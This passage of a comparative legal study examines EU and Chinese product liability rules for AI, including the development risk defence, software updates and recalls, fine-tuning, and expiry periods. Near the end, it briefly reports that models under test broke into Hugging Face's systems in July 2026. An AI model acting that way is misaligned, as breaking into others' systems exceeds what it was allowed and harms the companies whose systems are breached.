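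The exclusions for medicines would not help someone injured by a medical chatbot, because the chatbot is not a medicine. Only a general exclusion like Finland's covers AI. A developer might still argue that Finland cannot "maintain" its old exclusion for software, because the 1985 directive did not clearly cover software. On that argument, Finland would need a new exclusion that meets the stricter conditions. The better answer is that Finland is keeping the same rule for all products and the EU has changed what counts as a product.

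Jones Day warns that such differences could encourage claimants to shop for the most favourable court, but EU rules on cross-border claims reduce that risk. The law of the country where the injured person lives usually applies if the product was on sale there, so a German patient could not normally benefit from Finnish law by suing in Helsinki. But if the care robot skipped doses in both countries, the Finnish patient would receive compensation while the German patient might not.

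### Who should bear the unknown

This defence has been disputed since the first directive was being drafted. The Commission's 1976 proposal would have made manufacturers liable even for defects that science could not detect. The 1985 directive was a compromise that gave manufacturers the defence but let each member state exclude it.

Supporters of the defence have long emphasised innovation and insurance. In 1979 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, warned that insurance against unforeseeable risks would be expensive and could discourage innovation. According to Jones Day, Sweden and Germany now argue for keeping the defence because it makes insurance prices more predictable and preserves the incentive to innovate. Supporters can also argue that liability cannot make a developer guard against a danger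 that nobody can discover.

Undiscoverable defects are hard to insure against, and AI makes this harder. Suppose 10 million people use a model with an undiscoverable flaw that injures one user in 100,000, with an average loss of 50,000 euros. The 100 victims lose 5 million euros in total, or 50 cents per user, which the developer could easily add to its price. If the flaw instead injures one user in 100, the total is 5 billion euros. An insurer cannot tell in advance which figure to expect. It also cannot rely on most customers escaping harm, as it does with house fires, because they all use the same model.

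However, the example also shows why victims should not have to bear the loss. The defence saves each user 50 cents but leaves 100 people to bear losses of 50,000 euros each. The Commission wrote in 1979 that excluding liability for development risks would make the consumer "bear the risk of the unknown". Fault liability would rarely help these victims, because overlooking a danger that nobody could have discovered is hardly careless. Insurers can cap their payouts, and a developer can insure against the more likely losses and bear the rest itself. But if the losses bankrupt the developer, victims may go uncompensated even without the defence.

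Critics of the defence also argue that the manufacturer is best placed to learn about its product, and that having to pay for unknown dangers gives it a reason to look for them. The objective standard already provides some of this incentive, since a developer cannot protect itself by ignoring published research. That works well for glass bottles, which any laboratory can study. But outsiders often have only limited access to a frontier model and cannot examine how it was trained. A danger may therefore remain unknown unless the developer studies it, and doing so may produce the knowledge that defeats the defence. Courts could reduce this problem by asking what researchers with full access to the model could have discovered, but the Directive does not require them to.

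The defence may matter little in practice. A study by the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, for the Commission in the early 2000s found that manufacturers still made rather limited use of it. This weakens both the claim that manufacturers depend on the defence and the claim that it leaves many victims without compensation. But the study predates today's AI, and a model with millions of users could injure many people before anyone understood why.

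Article 8 allows governments to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who receive nothing because nobody is liable under the Directive. A state could therefore keep the defence and still compensate victims of undiscoverable defects by requiring AI developers to pay into a fund. The patient whose robot skipped a dose would not have to prove what science could have discovered. The fund could limit its total payments so that each developer would know its contribution in advance, but it might then not cover all the losses if a flaw injured one user in 100.

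## The Chinese treatment of defects nobody could have discovered

Chinese law also frees a manufacturer from liability for a defect that science could not detect. This defence matters only for AI that counts as a product, such as the software in a care robot. If a court treats an AI system as a service, the developer is liable only if it was careless, so it does not need the defence.

### Article 41 and the 2023 draft

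Under Article 41 of the Product Quality Law, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product into circulation, that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, or that the science and technology of that time could not reveal the defect. The third of these is the development risk defence.

Article 72 of the 2023 draft keeps all three defences. In SESEC's unofficial English translation, *Product Quality Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft for Comments)* (2023), the last one covers defects that "cannot be found using the science and technology" of the time. The drafters removed the word for "level", which probably changes nothing, and added that the defences apply unless the law provides otherwise. They mention only laws here, but "laws and administrative regulations" elsewhere in the draft. If the draft were enacted, the legislature could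 therefore remove the defence for makers of certain AI systems through a separate statute, but a ministry apparently could not.

Chinese law resembles European law here because it drew on it. Thomas's *The Product Liability System in China* concludes that the 1985 directive influenced China more than American law did. In both systems the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. But the revised Directive refers to the "objective" state of knowledge, and EU courts can draw on case law about which research counts. Article 41's test seems objective too, since it does not mention what the individual manufacturer knew, but it leaves open whether a manufacturer must know of research published only abroad. That question matters less for AI than for many other products, since Chinese and foreign AI researchers read largely the same papers.

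The main difference is the date used to judge whether a defect could have been discovered. Suppose that in March 2027 a company starts selling the care robot that skips a dose when a patient thanks it. Nobody could have discovered the fault then, but a university describes it in June. In September the robot skips a dose and the patient has a stroke. Under the revised Directive, the June study counts against the manufacturer if the company could still update the robot. Under Article 41, only the knowledge available in March counts, so a Chinese patient would have to rely on the separate duty to act on defects found after release, which covers only the additional harm.

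The 2023 draft keeps this fixed date, so its longer period for bringing claims would do little to help someone injured by a danger that was unknown at release.

The defence is unlikely to help a manufacturer whose product breaches a safety standard, because the people who wrote the standard must have known of the danger. It therefore matters mainly when a product is defective because it is unreasonably dangerous. Article 108 of the draft would make unreasonable danger the only definition of a defect.

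### What manufacturers argue in court

There appears to be no published count of how often Chinese courts have accepted the defence, or in what kinds of case. None of the recent cases that Chambers discusses was decided on that defence. In *Portrait of Development Risk as a Young Defence*, a comparative study, Arbour found few judgments in other countries either, despite a great deal of academic writing on the subject.

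According to Chambers, Chinese manufacturers usually deny that the product was defective or that it caused the injury. The Beijing Lawyers Association (2025) describes a typical example in *律师办理产品质量责任纠纷案件业务操作指引*, a handbook on product cases. A man was harvesting wheat on a slope in Sichuan when his tracked combine harvester hit a rock and overturned. He was thrown out and died. His family sued the manufacturer and the seller because the machine had no seat belt or anchor points for one.

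The courts found that the harvester met the national standard, which did not require seat belts on this type of machine. The family had not proved a defect or applied for an expert inspection in time, so they lost at trial and again on appeal in 2023. The manufacturer could not have used the development risk defence, because it is well known that a harvester can tip over on a slope. Most product accidents probably involve familiar dangers.

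Even when a danger is new, denying the defect can be easier for a manufacturer than proving that science could not have discovered it. Chambers lists technological development among the factors that courts consider when they decide how much safety consumers can reasonably expect. A manufacturer can therefore argue that its product was as safe as current technology allowed. The Beijing Lawyers Association notes, in connection with a dispute over automated driving, that judges usually find it hard to understand such technology fully. It is even harder for a lawyer to explain what every researcher in the field could or could not have known.

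AI could make the defence more important. The carmaker in the Taizhou case won because its manual disclosed the emergency brake's weakness, but no manufacturer can disclose a weakness that nobody knows about. If the patient proves that the care robot skipped her dose, its manufacturer will struggle to deny that the robot was defective, and the third defence may be the only one left.

### One failure under three rules

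Suppose the company also puts the robot's model into a phone app that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient thanks the app, it sometimes tells her that she has taken everything for the day. Twenty patients end up in hospital, and each loses 100,000 yuan.

A Chinese court that follows the Hangzhou judgment would apply fault liability to the app, and a developer is not at fault for missing a danger that nobody could have discovered. The table shows who would bear the 2 million yuan loss under each rule if the patients can prove the other requirements of their claim and the developer took the usual precautions.

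| | Strict liability with the defence | Strict liability without the defence | Fault liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where it applies** | The robot in China; both robot and app in most EU states | Both robot and app in Finland, if its bill passes | Probably the app in China |
| **Nobody could have discovered the danger** | Patients, if the company proves this | Company | Patients |
| **An accessible study described the danger, but no company tested for it** | Company | Company | Probably patients |
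| **The evidence leaves the court undecided** | Company | Company | Patients |

When everyone agrees that the danger was undiscoverable, fault liability and strict liability with the defence give the same result. They differ when the danger was merely unknown to the industry, because Article 41 refers to science and technology as a whole rather than to common practice. Fault liability therefore protects the developer from claims over many dangers that it could have discovered but, like its competitors, did not look for.

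The burden of proof widens this gap. Suppose one expert says an ordinary test would have revealed the link between thanks and skipped doses, another says nobody had reason to run that test, and the judge cannot decide between them. The company would have to compensate the robot's user but not the app's user, although the same model made the same mistake.

A developer can still be liable under a fault standard when the danger was unknown, because it has a duty to warn. If the app included no instruction for patients to check their doses against the pharmacy's label, a court could find the developer at fault for that omission, regardless of what scientists knew about the effect of thanking the app.

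### Whether to limit the defence for AI

Chinese scholars were discussing the defence before chatbots became popular. In *人工智能产品发展风险抗辩制度的理论冲突与平衡协调* (2020), Hu Yuancong calls a development risk defence for AI products imperative. Hu wants the defence to encourage the industry while restraining harmful uses of the technology, but acknowledges that safety can conflict with usefulness and fairness with efficiency. Article 41 already applies to all products, so the practical question is how far it should protect AI producers.

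Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2021), of Zhengzhou University, would keep the defence but rarely let it succeed. In *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, they propose making the designers of AI systems strictly liable alongside manufacturers and letting both use the defence, so that developers still have a reason to innovate. A designer would be liable for any risk that existing technology could identify in advance, even if no system could avoid it. German and English courts took a similar approach in cases about exploding bottles and infected blood.

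They add that the designer of a system that learns can foresee that it will make decisions nobody predicted, and so cannot use that unpredictability as a defence. Their example is a self-driving car that learns to drift and causes an accident by drifting into a parking space. They call this a design flaw, because the designer should not have let the car learn the manoeuvre.

The example is convincing but easy, because a designer can list manoeuvres that a car must not learn. No designer could list every accidental link that a model might form, such as the one between politeness and skipped doses. Like Izquierdo Grau's, this argument would almost eliminate the defence for systems that learn. A legislature that wants that result should say so in the statute.

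Zheng would limit the defence according to the risk level of the AI system. For example, a robot that hands out medicine might lose the defence while a robot vacuum cleaner kept it. Such a rule could effectively abolish the defence for the most dangerous systems. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024) goes further and makes the type of liability depend on risk, for both products and services. High-risk AI would fall under strict liability, limited-risk AI under presumed fault and low-risk AI under ordinary fault liability. If the care robot and the medicine app both counted as high-risk, their users would have the same claim. However, the developer would not be the first to answer for the harm, so a company that only supplied the model might avoid the initial lawsuit.

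Xu Rongling (2025) objects in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* that liability based on risk levels confuses administrative law with tort law, the law on compensating injuries. Regulators classify technologies to supervise them, while tort law traditionally depends on which of the victim's rights has been harmed. If a care robot and a vacuum cleaner each tripped someone because of an undiscoverable defect, and both victims broke a hip, a risk-based rule might give one full compensation and the other nothing. Xu accepts that traditional rules deal poorly with AI risks that are severe and costly to investigate, and would let tort law address some of them through general principles.

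This objection is stronger against risk-based liability as a whole than against removing one defence. Legislators already treat some kinds of product differently, and the revised Directive lets member states exclude the defence for specific categories. A more serious problem is that regulators assign risk levels based on known dangers. An undiscoverable danger may well appear in a system that everyone considered harmless, and a rule that removed the defence only for high-risk AI would not help its victims.

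Zheng's other proposal avoids this problem by tying the defence to a duty to observe the product after sale. A manufacturer that ignored early complaints about skipped doses could then lose the defence, whatever the robot's official risk level. This would bring Chinese law closer to the EU's rule that knowledge gained after release can count. But observation cannot help the first victim if there was nothing to observe before that injury. A strict version of the rule could also deny the defence to a manufacturer whose failure to observe made no difference. The duty would also need limits, because the records that reveal a skipped dose may contain a patient's private conversations.

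The 2023 draft contains part of such a duty but does not connect it to the defence. Article 16 would require a manufacturer to report an accident involving death, injury, major illness or large property damage within two days of learning of it, and to submit an investigation report within seven working days of that first report. A manufacturer that failed to report would face a fine of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, but it could still argue in court that the defect had been undiscoverable.

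Other experts want to reduce the burden on AI companies. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a forum by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), Zhang describes a scholars' draft of an AI law that would exempt companies that complied with the rules from some administrative and criminal penalties, but not from paying compensation. Zhou proposes excusing companies that exercised due diligence. If such a rule covered injuries caused by products, a careful manufacturer would escape liability even for discoverable defects, and strict liability would become fault liability. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a Chinese research institute for information technology, argues that unbalanced liability discourages investment and that companies offering AI services often have little control over the underlying technology. This lack of control is a reason to let the service company recover its costs from the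 model's developer, but a weak reason to leave the injured person without compensation.

### The product safety sandbox

Article 60 of the 2023 draft would create the sandbox for supervised trials of new products, to encourage innovation, reduce risks and protect consumers. The article is only one sentence long and does not specify which products could enter, how many consumers could take part or who would pay if someone were injured.

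Nothing in the draft suggests that taking part would free a manufacturer from liability. Article 60 is in the chapter on promoting quality, while the rules on compensation are in another chapter, and Article 72 does not list participation among its defences. Article 72 also says "unless the law provides otherwise", but this phrase allows exceptions to the defences and does not create new ones.

A trial could still affect a lawsuit through the evidence it produces. Suppose 500 robots each have ten conversations a day for 90 days, or 450,000 conversations in total. If the robot skips a dose once in every 1,000 conversations, the trial should produce about 450 failures, and a manufacturer that overlooked them could hardly call the defect undiscoverable. If the fault appears only once in 100 million conversations, the trial has less than a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it. Finding no failures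 would then be weak evidence of whether another method, such as studying the model's internal workings, could have revealed the fault. In a case under fault liability, the same trial would be useful evidence that the developer had been careful.

Article 51 might affect the care robot more directly. It would require manufacturers of products for elderly or disabled people to assess the products' safety risks before release and keep records of the assessment. A manufacturer that skipped this assessment would find it hard to persuade a judge that nobody could have discovered the defect.

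Article 57 of the draft also calls for better insurance and compensation arrangements for the first units of major technical equipment. These might help the buyer of a new industrial machine, but they would probably not cover a household robot or a phone app. The draft sets up no fund for people injured by defects that nobody could have discovered.

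## Updates, learning after release and the duty to repair

The developer of an AI system can usually change it after release, sometimes without the user noticing. EU law ties liability to this ability, while Chinese law relies on a separate duty to act on defects discovered later.

### How long a manufacturer keeps control

"Manufacturer's control" has two meanings in Article 4 of the revised EU Directive. A manufacturer controls a change to its product if it makes the change itself, or authorises or consents to someone else making it. It also controls the product for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through another company.

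Under the second meaning, a company has control if it is able to supply updates, whether or not it has promised to. If a company sells a kitchen robot in 2027 and announces in 2030 that it will no longer support it, the company still has control as long as it could send the robot an update. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has control until it switches the chatbot off. A company that has closed down no longer has control, though there may then be nobody to sue.

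When judging a product's safety under Article 7, courts consider the time of release or, if the manufacturer retains control after that, the time when the product leaves its control. If the manufacturer still controls the robot when it injures someone, a court can therefore ask what safety the public expected on the day of the accident. Suppose that by 2029 people expect every kitchen robot to switch off an unattended hob. The company could not defend its 2027 robot merely by pointing out that few people expected this in 2027.

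A better update does not by itself make the earlier version defective, so the company need not give every old robot its latest features. But the Directive does not specify how quickly expectations of an old product rise. A court would probably expect a software safeguard sooner than one that needs a new sensor.

Control has the same effect on knowledge, because research that appears while the company still has control can defeat the development risk defence.

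### Defects that arise after release

The revised Directive frees a manufacturer if the defect probably did not exist at release. This defence suits a charger that a careless repairer damaged. Article 11(2) takes it away if the defect is due to one of four causes within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service
- software, including updates
- the lack of an update needed to maintain safety
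- a substantial modification, meaning a change large enough for EU law to treat the result as a new product

An online database of cooking temperatures could be a related service for the kitchen robot. If someone enters a wrong temperature for frying oil in June and the oil catches fire, the manufacturer cannot argue that the robot worked perfectly in February. The same applies if the manufacturer's own update disables a safety timer. A missing update is less obvious, because the robot's program stays the same while the danger grows. For example, criminals might find a way to take over the robot and turn on the hob. If the manufacturer could have closed the security gap and did not, it cannot argue that the robot was secure when it was new.

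A manufacturer can be liable for a defect in a part that another company supplied. The recitals to the European Union's adopted *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) give the example of a smart television that its manufacturer presents as including a video app. If the app is defective, the television's manufacturer is liable alongside the app's developer, even if the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. A robot maker that advertises a third party's recipe app as part of its product would be liable for defects in that app in the same way.

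Article 11(2) removes only the defence that the defect arose later, so the manufacturer is not liable for every accident after an update.

The same reasoning applies to learning after release. Suppose the robot adapts to each household and learns to keep raising the temperature because one owner likes crisp food. The dangerous setting did not exist when the robot left the factory. But the learning comes from the manufacturer's software, and Article 7 requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to learn. The recitals mention machine-learning algorithms as a source of later defects for which a manufacturer remains liable.

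A robot that learns offline and cannot receive updates is harder to classify. The manufacturer could argue that it no longer controlled the robot after the sale and that the defect arose in the owner's kitchen. The owner could reply that the defect existed from the start, because the manufacturer designed a robot that could learn to overheat oil. The owner's argument is stronger, since the legislators hold manufacturers responsible for designing products that can develop unexpected behaviour.

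### Missing and refused updates

The revised Directive does not create a duty to update (Recital 51), although Article 11(2) makes a manufacturer liable for some harm that a missing update causes. An owner therefore cannot use the Directive to demand a repair before anyone is hurt. Under the Directive, a developer that learns of a danger can repair the system, withdraw it, or leave it unchanged and pay for the injuries.

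Other EU laws do impose such duties. Two 2019 directives on consumer contracts require sellers of smart goods and suppliers of digital content to provide the updates, including security updates, needed to keep the goods or content in conformity with the contract. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected products to deal with vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years. If a manufacturer breaches a mandatory safety rule of this kind, an injured person may be able to rely on the presumption that the product was defective.

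Users of a cloud chatbot cannot refuse an update, because the developer changes the model on its own servers, but the owner of a robot may be able to refuse one. According to recital 51, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it, because the installation was outside the manufacturer's control.

This does not excuse a defect that was present at release. Suppose the robot had a faulty safety timer from its first day, the company later sent out a repair, and the owner ignored it. The company could not use the defence that Article 11(2) restricts, because the defect was there from the start. It would have to argue that the owner was partly at fault, which can reduce or remove the compensation under Article 13. The clarity of the company's message would matter. An owner who ignored a message about a fire risk is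 more to blame than one who skipped "performance improvements", or who refused the update because it would also have removed a function she had paid for.

If a care home ignores the update and a resident is burned, the resident is not at fault. If the defect existed at release, she could claim her full loss from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from the home under national law.

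### When claims expire

Under Article 17, an injured person loses the right to compensation ten years after the product's release unless she has sued by then. The period is 25 years if she could not sue in time because a personal injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but ordinary updates do not, so a company can repair a robot with monthly updates without prolonging its liability.

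Article 45 of the NPCSC's *Product Quality Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the statute in force, also sets a ten-year limit, which runs from the product's delivery to its first consumer. If the manufacturer has stated a longer period of safe use, the limit does not apply until that period ends. The law does not extend the limit for injuries that appear late. The 2023 draft would extend it to twenty years for all kinds of damage.

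The table assumes that the kitchen robot reached its first owner in February 2027, the month of its release, and that nobody substantially modified it or promised a longer safe life. The lung disease comes from fumes that the robot produced in its first year by overheating pans.

| Damage | EU: revised Directive | China: law in force | China: 2023 draft (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire damages the kitchen in 2039** | Too late | Too late | In time |
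| **Lung disease appears in 2039** | In time | Too late | In time |
| **Lung disease appears in 2049** | In time | Too late | Too late |

The draft would therefore give claimants more time than EU law for late damage to property, but less time for very late illness. The expiry periods will rarely matter for chatbots, because developers replace models long before ten years have passed, but they matter more for robots and cars.

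### The Chinese duty to act on a discovered defect

When a defect is discovered after release, Article 1206 of China's Civil Code requires the manufacturer or seller to act promptly, for example by halting sales, warning users or organising a recall. If the company acts too late or its measures are ineffective, it is liable for the additional damage, according to the translation in China Justice Observer's *Civil Code of China* (2020). It must also bear the necessary expenses of people affected by a recall.

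Chambers adds that a warning may have to explain how to use the product safely as well as name the danger. For a kitchen robot, the message "do not leave the robot alone with hot oil" would be more useful than a general notice about a software problem.

The Civil Code does not define the added damage. A narrow reading covers only the worsening of an existing injury. If the robot starts a fire four months after the company learned of the danger, the company could argue that the damage is new rather than added. It makes more sense to read the words broadly, so that the company must compensate for all harm that timely action would have prevented. Warnings are meant to protect people who have not yet been hurt, and the narrow reading would leave most of them without compensation.

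Article 1206 also does not specify who must discover the defect. A company could claim that it never read a study describing the danger. Under the EU's test for the development risk defence, an accessible study counts even if the company never read it. Article 1206 sets no fixed deadline for acting either. Retraining a model may take months, but a company can warn its customers or switch off a dangerous function within hours. A court could therefore accept a slow repair but still find that the company took these faster steps too late.

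If a court treats a chatbot as a service, Article 1206 does not apply to it. Article 19 of China's consumer protection law partly fills this gap. As translated by AppInChina, it covers defects in "goods or services" that endanger people or property. A business that discovers such a defect must immediately report it to the authorities, notify consumers and take measures such as issuing an alert or suspending sales. The 2023 measures on generative AI also require providers to correct illegal content they discover, for example by training the model further. A wrong cooking temperature is dangerous but not normally illegal content, so the consumer law is the better basis for a duty to act on it.

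### Punitive damages

A company may also owe punitive damages under Article 1207 if it breaches Article 1206 or knowingly makes or sells a defective product. Both cases require death or serious harm to someone's health, so property damage alone is not enough.

The Civil Code allows "corresponding" punitive damages and sets no ceiling. The consumer law allows punitive damages of up to twice the loss if a business knowingly provides defective goods or services that kill someone or seriously damage their health. Because this rule covers services, it could apply to a chatbot that falls outside product liability. If a user who paid for a medical chatbot lost 300,000 yuan, she could ask for up to 600,000 yuan more, but she would have to prove that the provider knew of the defect.

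Article 79 of the 2023 draft, in SESEC's translation, sets the same ceiling. The draft would therefore cap product liability awards that the Civil Code leaves uncapped.

The draft's recall rules are more ambitious. Article 17 would apply when products of the same batch, model or category share a defect in design, manufacture or warnings. Software fits this description well because every copy has the same fault, though the draft does not mention software. The manufacturer would have to stop production, report to the regulator, notify consumers and recall the product. Under Articles 39 and 40, regulators could investigate a suspected defect and order a recall if the manufacturer refused.

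The fine for failing to carry out a recall would be at most 500,000 yuan, which is little for a large technology company. The penalty for knowingly selling an unreasonably dangerous product would be much higher, normally one to five times the value of the goods.

### Cars: recalls by remote update

China's most detailed rules on software updates cover cars. When a carmaker repairs a software defect remotely, Chinese regulators treat the repair as a recall. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7 electric cars and repaired them with a software update. Wu Bofeng (2026), in *新能源车召回数量呈下降趋势*, reports that the cars' motorway driver assistance could fail to recognise or handle extreme situations, which raised the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in.

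According to the Internet Info Agency (2026), only 13 of China's 190 vehicle recalls in 2025 were remote, but they covered 1.756 million of the 6.846 million vehicles recalled. That is about 135,000 vehicles per remote recall, compared with about 29,000 for each of the others. In 2024, 19 remote recalls covered 4.068 million vehicles.

央视新闻 reports that carmakers had notified the market regulator of 4,047 update campaigns by the end of 2024. Most updates are not recalls, so it is tempting for a carmaker to repair a dangerous defect quietly and call the repair an improvement. Owners would then not learn that they had been at risk, and someone injured before the update would lose useful evidence.

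China's industry ministry and market regulator responded with a joint notice in February 2025. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, a law firm's commentary, explains that it divides updates into four classes:

| Update | What the carmaker must do first |
|---|---|
| **Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged** | File the update with the regulators |
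| **Changes the main technical parameters** | Obtain a permit for the change and file the update |
| **Concerns autonomous driving functions** | Obtain a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market |
| **Removes a defect or carries out a recall** | Follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars |

The duty to stop production has no counterpart in the revised Directive, which deals only with compensation. This duty also makes admitting a defect expensive. The Standard's *China mandates regulatory approvals for autonomous driving software upgrades* notes that it is also uncertain whether owners of cars that receive such an update can return them for a refund.

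The notice covers cars whose systems assist a driver who remains in charge. Its technical guide, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南* (2025), requires carmakers to test the functions and code of each update and to keep both the original software and later versions. Those archives could help an inspector who needs the version that was running on the day of an accident. Before installing an update, the carmaker must explain its purpose and effects and get the user's confirmation. A Chinese driver can therefore refuse even a safety repair, but the Civil Code lets a court reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

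Carmakers must also keep looking for dangers that nobody has identified. The industry ministry's explanation of the notice, *推动智能网联汽车产业持续健康发展* (2025), describes supervised tests that begin after a car is approved for production and usually last no more than 24 months. They focus on hazards that earlier tests missed and on sudden changes in traffic. If a car with active driver assistance has an accident, the carmaker must report it within 48 hours, or within 24 if someone is hurt or killed. Each report makes it harder for the company to claim later, under Article 1206, that it had not discovered the defect.

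China's mandatory standard GB 44496-2024, which took effect in January 2026, sets technical minimums for vehicle software updates. Carmakers must have a system for managing updates and must protect them against tampering. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. An update that leaves a car without working brakes would breach the standard, and the breach would help an injured driver prove a defect.

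In August 2025 the market regulator published a further draft notice for comment (SAMR, 2025). It would bar carmakers from sending users insufficiently tested software, using updates to hide defects, or letting drivers switch off the system that checks whether they are paying attention.

According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), regulators can fine a carmaker 1 to 10 percent of the value of the defective cars if it hides a defect or refuses to carry out an ordered recall. For 100,000 cars worth 200,000 yuan each, the fine would be between 200 million and 2 billion yuan. The fines don't go to injured people, who still have to sue.

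Remote recalls can reach old products too. In February 2026 NIO recalled 246,200 cars, the oldest built in March 2018, because their instrument displays could go blank, and it repaired them with an update (Internet Info Agency 2026). Frontier developers have at least as much access to the models on their own servers as NIO has to its cars, but no comparable Chinese rules define when a repair to a chatbot counts as a recall.

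### One timeline under both systems

Suppose a developer releases a kitchen robot in February 2027. If its owner switches languages mid-conversation, the robot's model can lose the record of which hobs are on. Nobody could have discovered this in February. In May a university publishes a study of the failure. In June the developer sends every robot an update that adds recipes but doesn't fix the failure. In September a robot leaves hot oil on a hob, and the resulting fire burns its owner's hands.

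If the owner is Jana, who lives in Leipzig, the revised Directive applies because the robot came onto the market after 8 December 2026. The June update shows that the developer still had control. A court can therefore take account of the safety people expected in September and of the study published in May. The developer cannot use the defence that the defect arose later, both because the fault was there in February and because a necessary safety update was missing. It is very likely liable for Jana's whole loss.

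The Directive gives the developer no grace period for writing a repair. If the fire had broken out the day after the study appeared, the developer could argue that nobody was entitled to expect an immediate repair, or that the knowledge was not yet accessible. By September neither argument would help, because the developer could at least have told owners to use only one language while cooking.

For Ms Zhou, an owner in Chengdu, the result depends partly on when her robot entered circulation. If she received it in February, the developer may escape responsibility for the original defect, because liability under Article 41 of the Product Quality Law depends on what could be discovered at that time. Ms Zhou would then have to rely on Article 1206 and argue that the defect had been known since May, that the developer had done nothing about it, and that a warning would have prevented the fire.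 On the broader reading of Article 1206, she too should recover her whole loss.

If her robot left the factory in July, her claim is simpler. It entered circulation after the study appeared, so the development risk defence fails and ordinary strict liability applies. Two neighbours with identical robots and burns could therefore need different arguments. EU law avoids this difference because the developer controlled both robots in September.

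Ms Zhou might also obtain punitive damages, which Jana could not get under the Directive. Ms Zhou would have to show that her burns were serious and that the developer had failed in its duty to act or had kept selling the robot knowing it was defective. An internal message sent in June with the words "leave the language problem for the autumn" would be strong evidence.

Suppose the developer also sells the model as an online agent that controls other companies' hobs. In Germany the agent is a product, and the analysis hardly changes. A Chinese court might apply fault liability because the agent has no physical carrier. The table shows how different facts would change the outcome.

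| What happened | EU: robot or online agent | China, law in force: robot | China, law in force: online agent under fault liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire in April, before the study** | No liability if the development risk defence succeeds | Same | No liability if the developer was careful |
| **Fire in September, with no repair or warning** | Liable | Liable for harm that timely action would have prevented | Probably liable, because the developer ignored a published danger |
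| **The June update itself caused the fault** | Liable | Unclear, because the defect did not exist at release | Liable if it tested the update carelessly |
| **The developer offered a repair in June, but the robot's owner refused it** | Liable, but compensation may fall or disappear | Probably not liable if the warning and repair were timely and effective | Not applicable, because the developer can change the model itself |

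The largest gap in Chinese law concerns faulty updates. China's defence for defects that did not exist at release has no exception like the EU's Article 11(2). The robot's owner could argue that the June version entered circulation in June, either as a separate product or as a renewed version of the robot. Treating it that way would be fair, since the developer chose to send it to every customer, but neither current Chinese statutes nor the 2023 draft provide for this. If that argument failed, she would have to prove that the developer was careless or reacted too slowly after discovering the fault.

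### Retraining, filters and fine-tuning

Under EU law, a substantial modification to a model restarts the expiry period and can make another company a manufacturer. To define this term, Article 4 first refers to the thresholds in EU or national product safety rules. The AI Act sets one for high-risk systems, based on whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial assessment and whether the change affects compliance or the system's intended purpose.

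Where no such threshold exists, the Directive has its own test. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk.

Suppose the developer retrains its cooking model every month on new recipes. The developer planned this from the start and the robot still only cooks, so the retraining is probably not a substantial modification. If one round unexpectedly enables the robot to mix cleaning products, the change probably is substantial, because it adds a new function and a new hazard. Under the recitals, a system's own continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification, from the time the change actually occurs.

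A developer might try to avoid this result by writing in its risk assessment that the model "may acquire any ability". A court should not accept this as evidence that the developer foresaw a specific change. If it did, the developer would have shown that it expected dangerous new abilities and released the model anyway.

A change to a filter may meet the test even though it leaves the model's weights alone. If a chatbot's developer removes a filter that blocked instructions for mixing chemicals at home, the risk increases. Whether the chatbot's "original performance" has changed is less clear, but there is a good case that it has, because the chatbot now answers questions it used to refuse. A stricter filter usually reduces the risk and so does not meet the test. But if it also blocks first-aid advice for burns in a product sold for emergencies, it creates a new hazard.

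Fine-tuning by a customer, meaning further training on the customer's own examples, also raises the question of who controls the change. If a company fine-tunes a general chatbot to advise patients about medicines and sells the result, the new purpose and the risk of wrong doses may well make this a substantial modification. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act suggest that a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. Fine-tuning normally uses far less. But this threshold concerns duties under the AI Act, and computing power is a poor measure of danger to patients, since a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

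If a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's own online tool to make a medical chatbot, the developer has probably authorised the change. If so, the change is within the developer's control, and the developer cannot argue in its defence that the defect arose after release. The company is also a manufacturer if it sells the chatbot under its own name, so a patient could sue either the company or the developer.

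If the company downloads the model and fine-tunes it against the developer's wishes, Article 8 treats the company as the manufacturer of the modified product. The developer can argue that its original model did not have the defect, and the company can escape liability if it proves that the defect is in a part its fine-tuning did not affect. That will be difficult to prove for a neural network, because fine-tuning for one task can change the model's behaviour in others.

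Many developers publish models under licences that allow anyone to modify them. It is unclear whether such a licence amounts to consent under Article 4. If it does, a commercial developer would be responsible for changes it never saw, because the licence authorises every modification. A court might instead require consent to a particular change or kind of change. This would match the rule for connected services, where merely making a connection technically possible is not consent.

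Chinese law has no concept of substantial modification. A company that puts a fine-tuned model into its own robot is the robot's manufacturer, so an injured owner can sue it without identifying who trained the model. If the company offers the model only as an online service, an injured user will probably have to show which company was careless, the one that fine-tuned the model or the one that originally trained it.

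## Harm caused by tests before release

An AI model can harm people while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Strict liability generally does not cover such harm in the EU or China, because both exempt manufacturers from liability for products they have not yet released.

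### When a model counts as released

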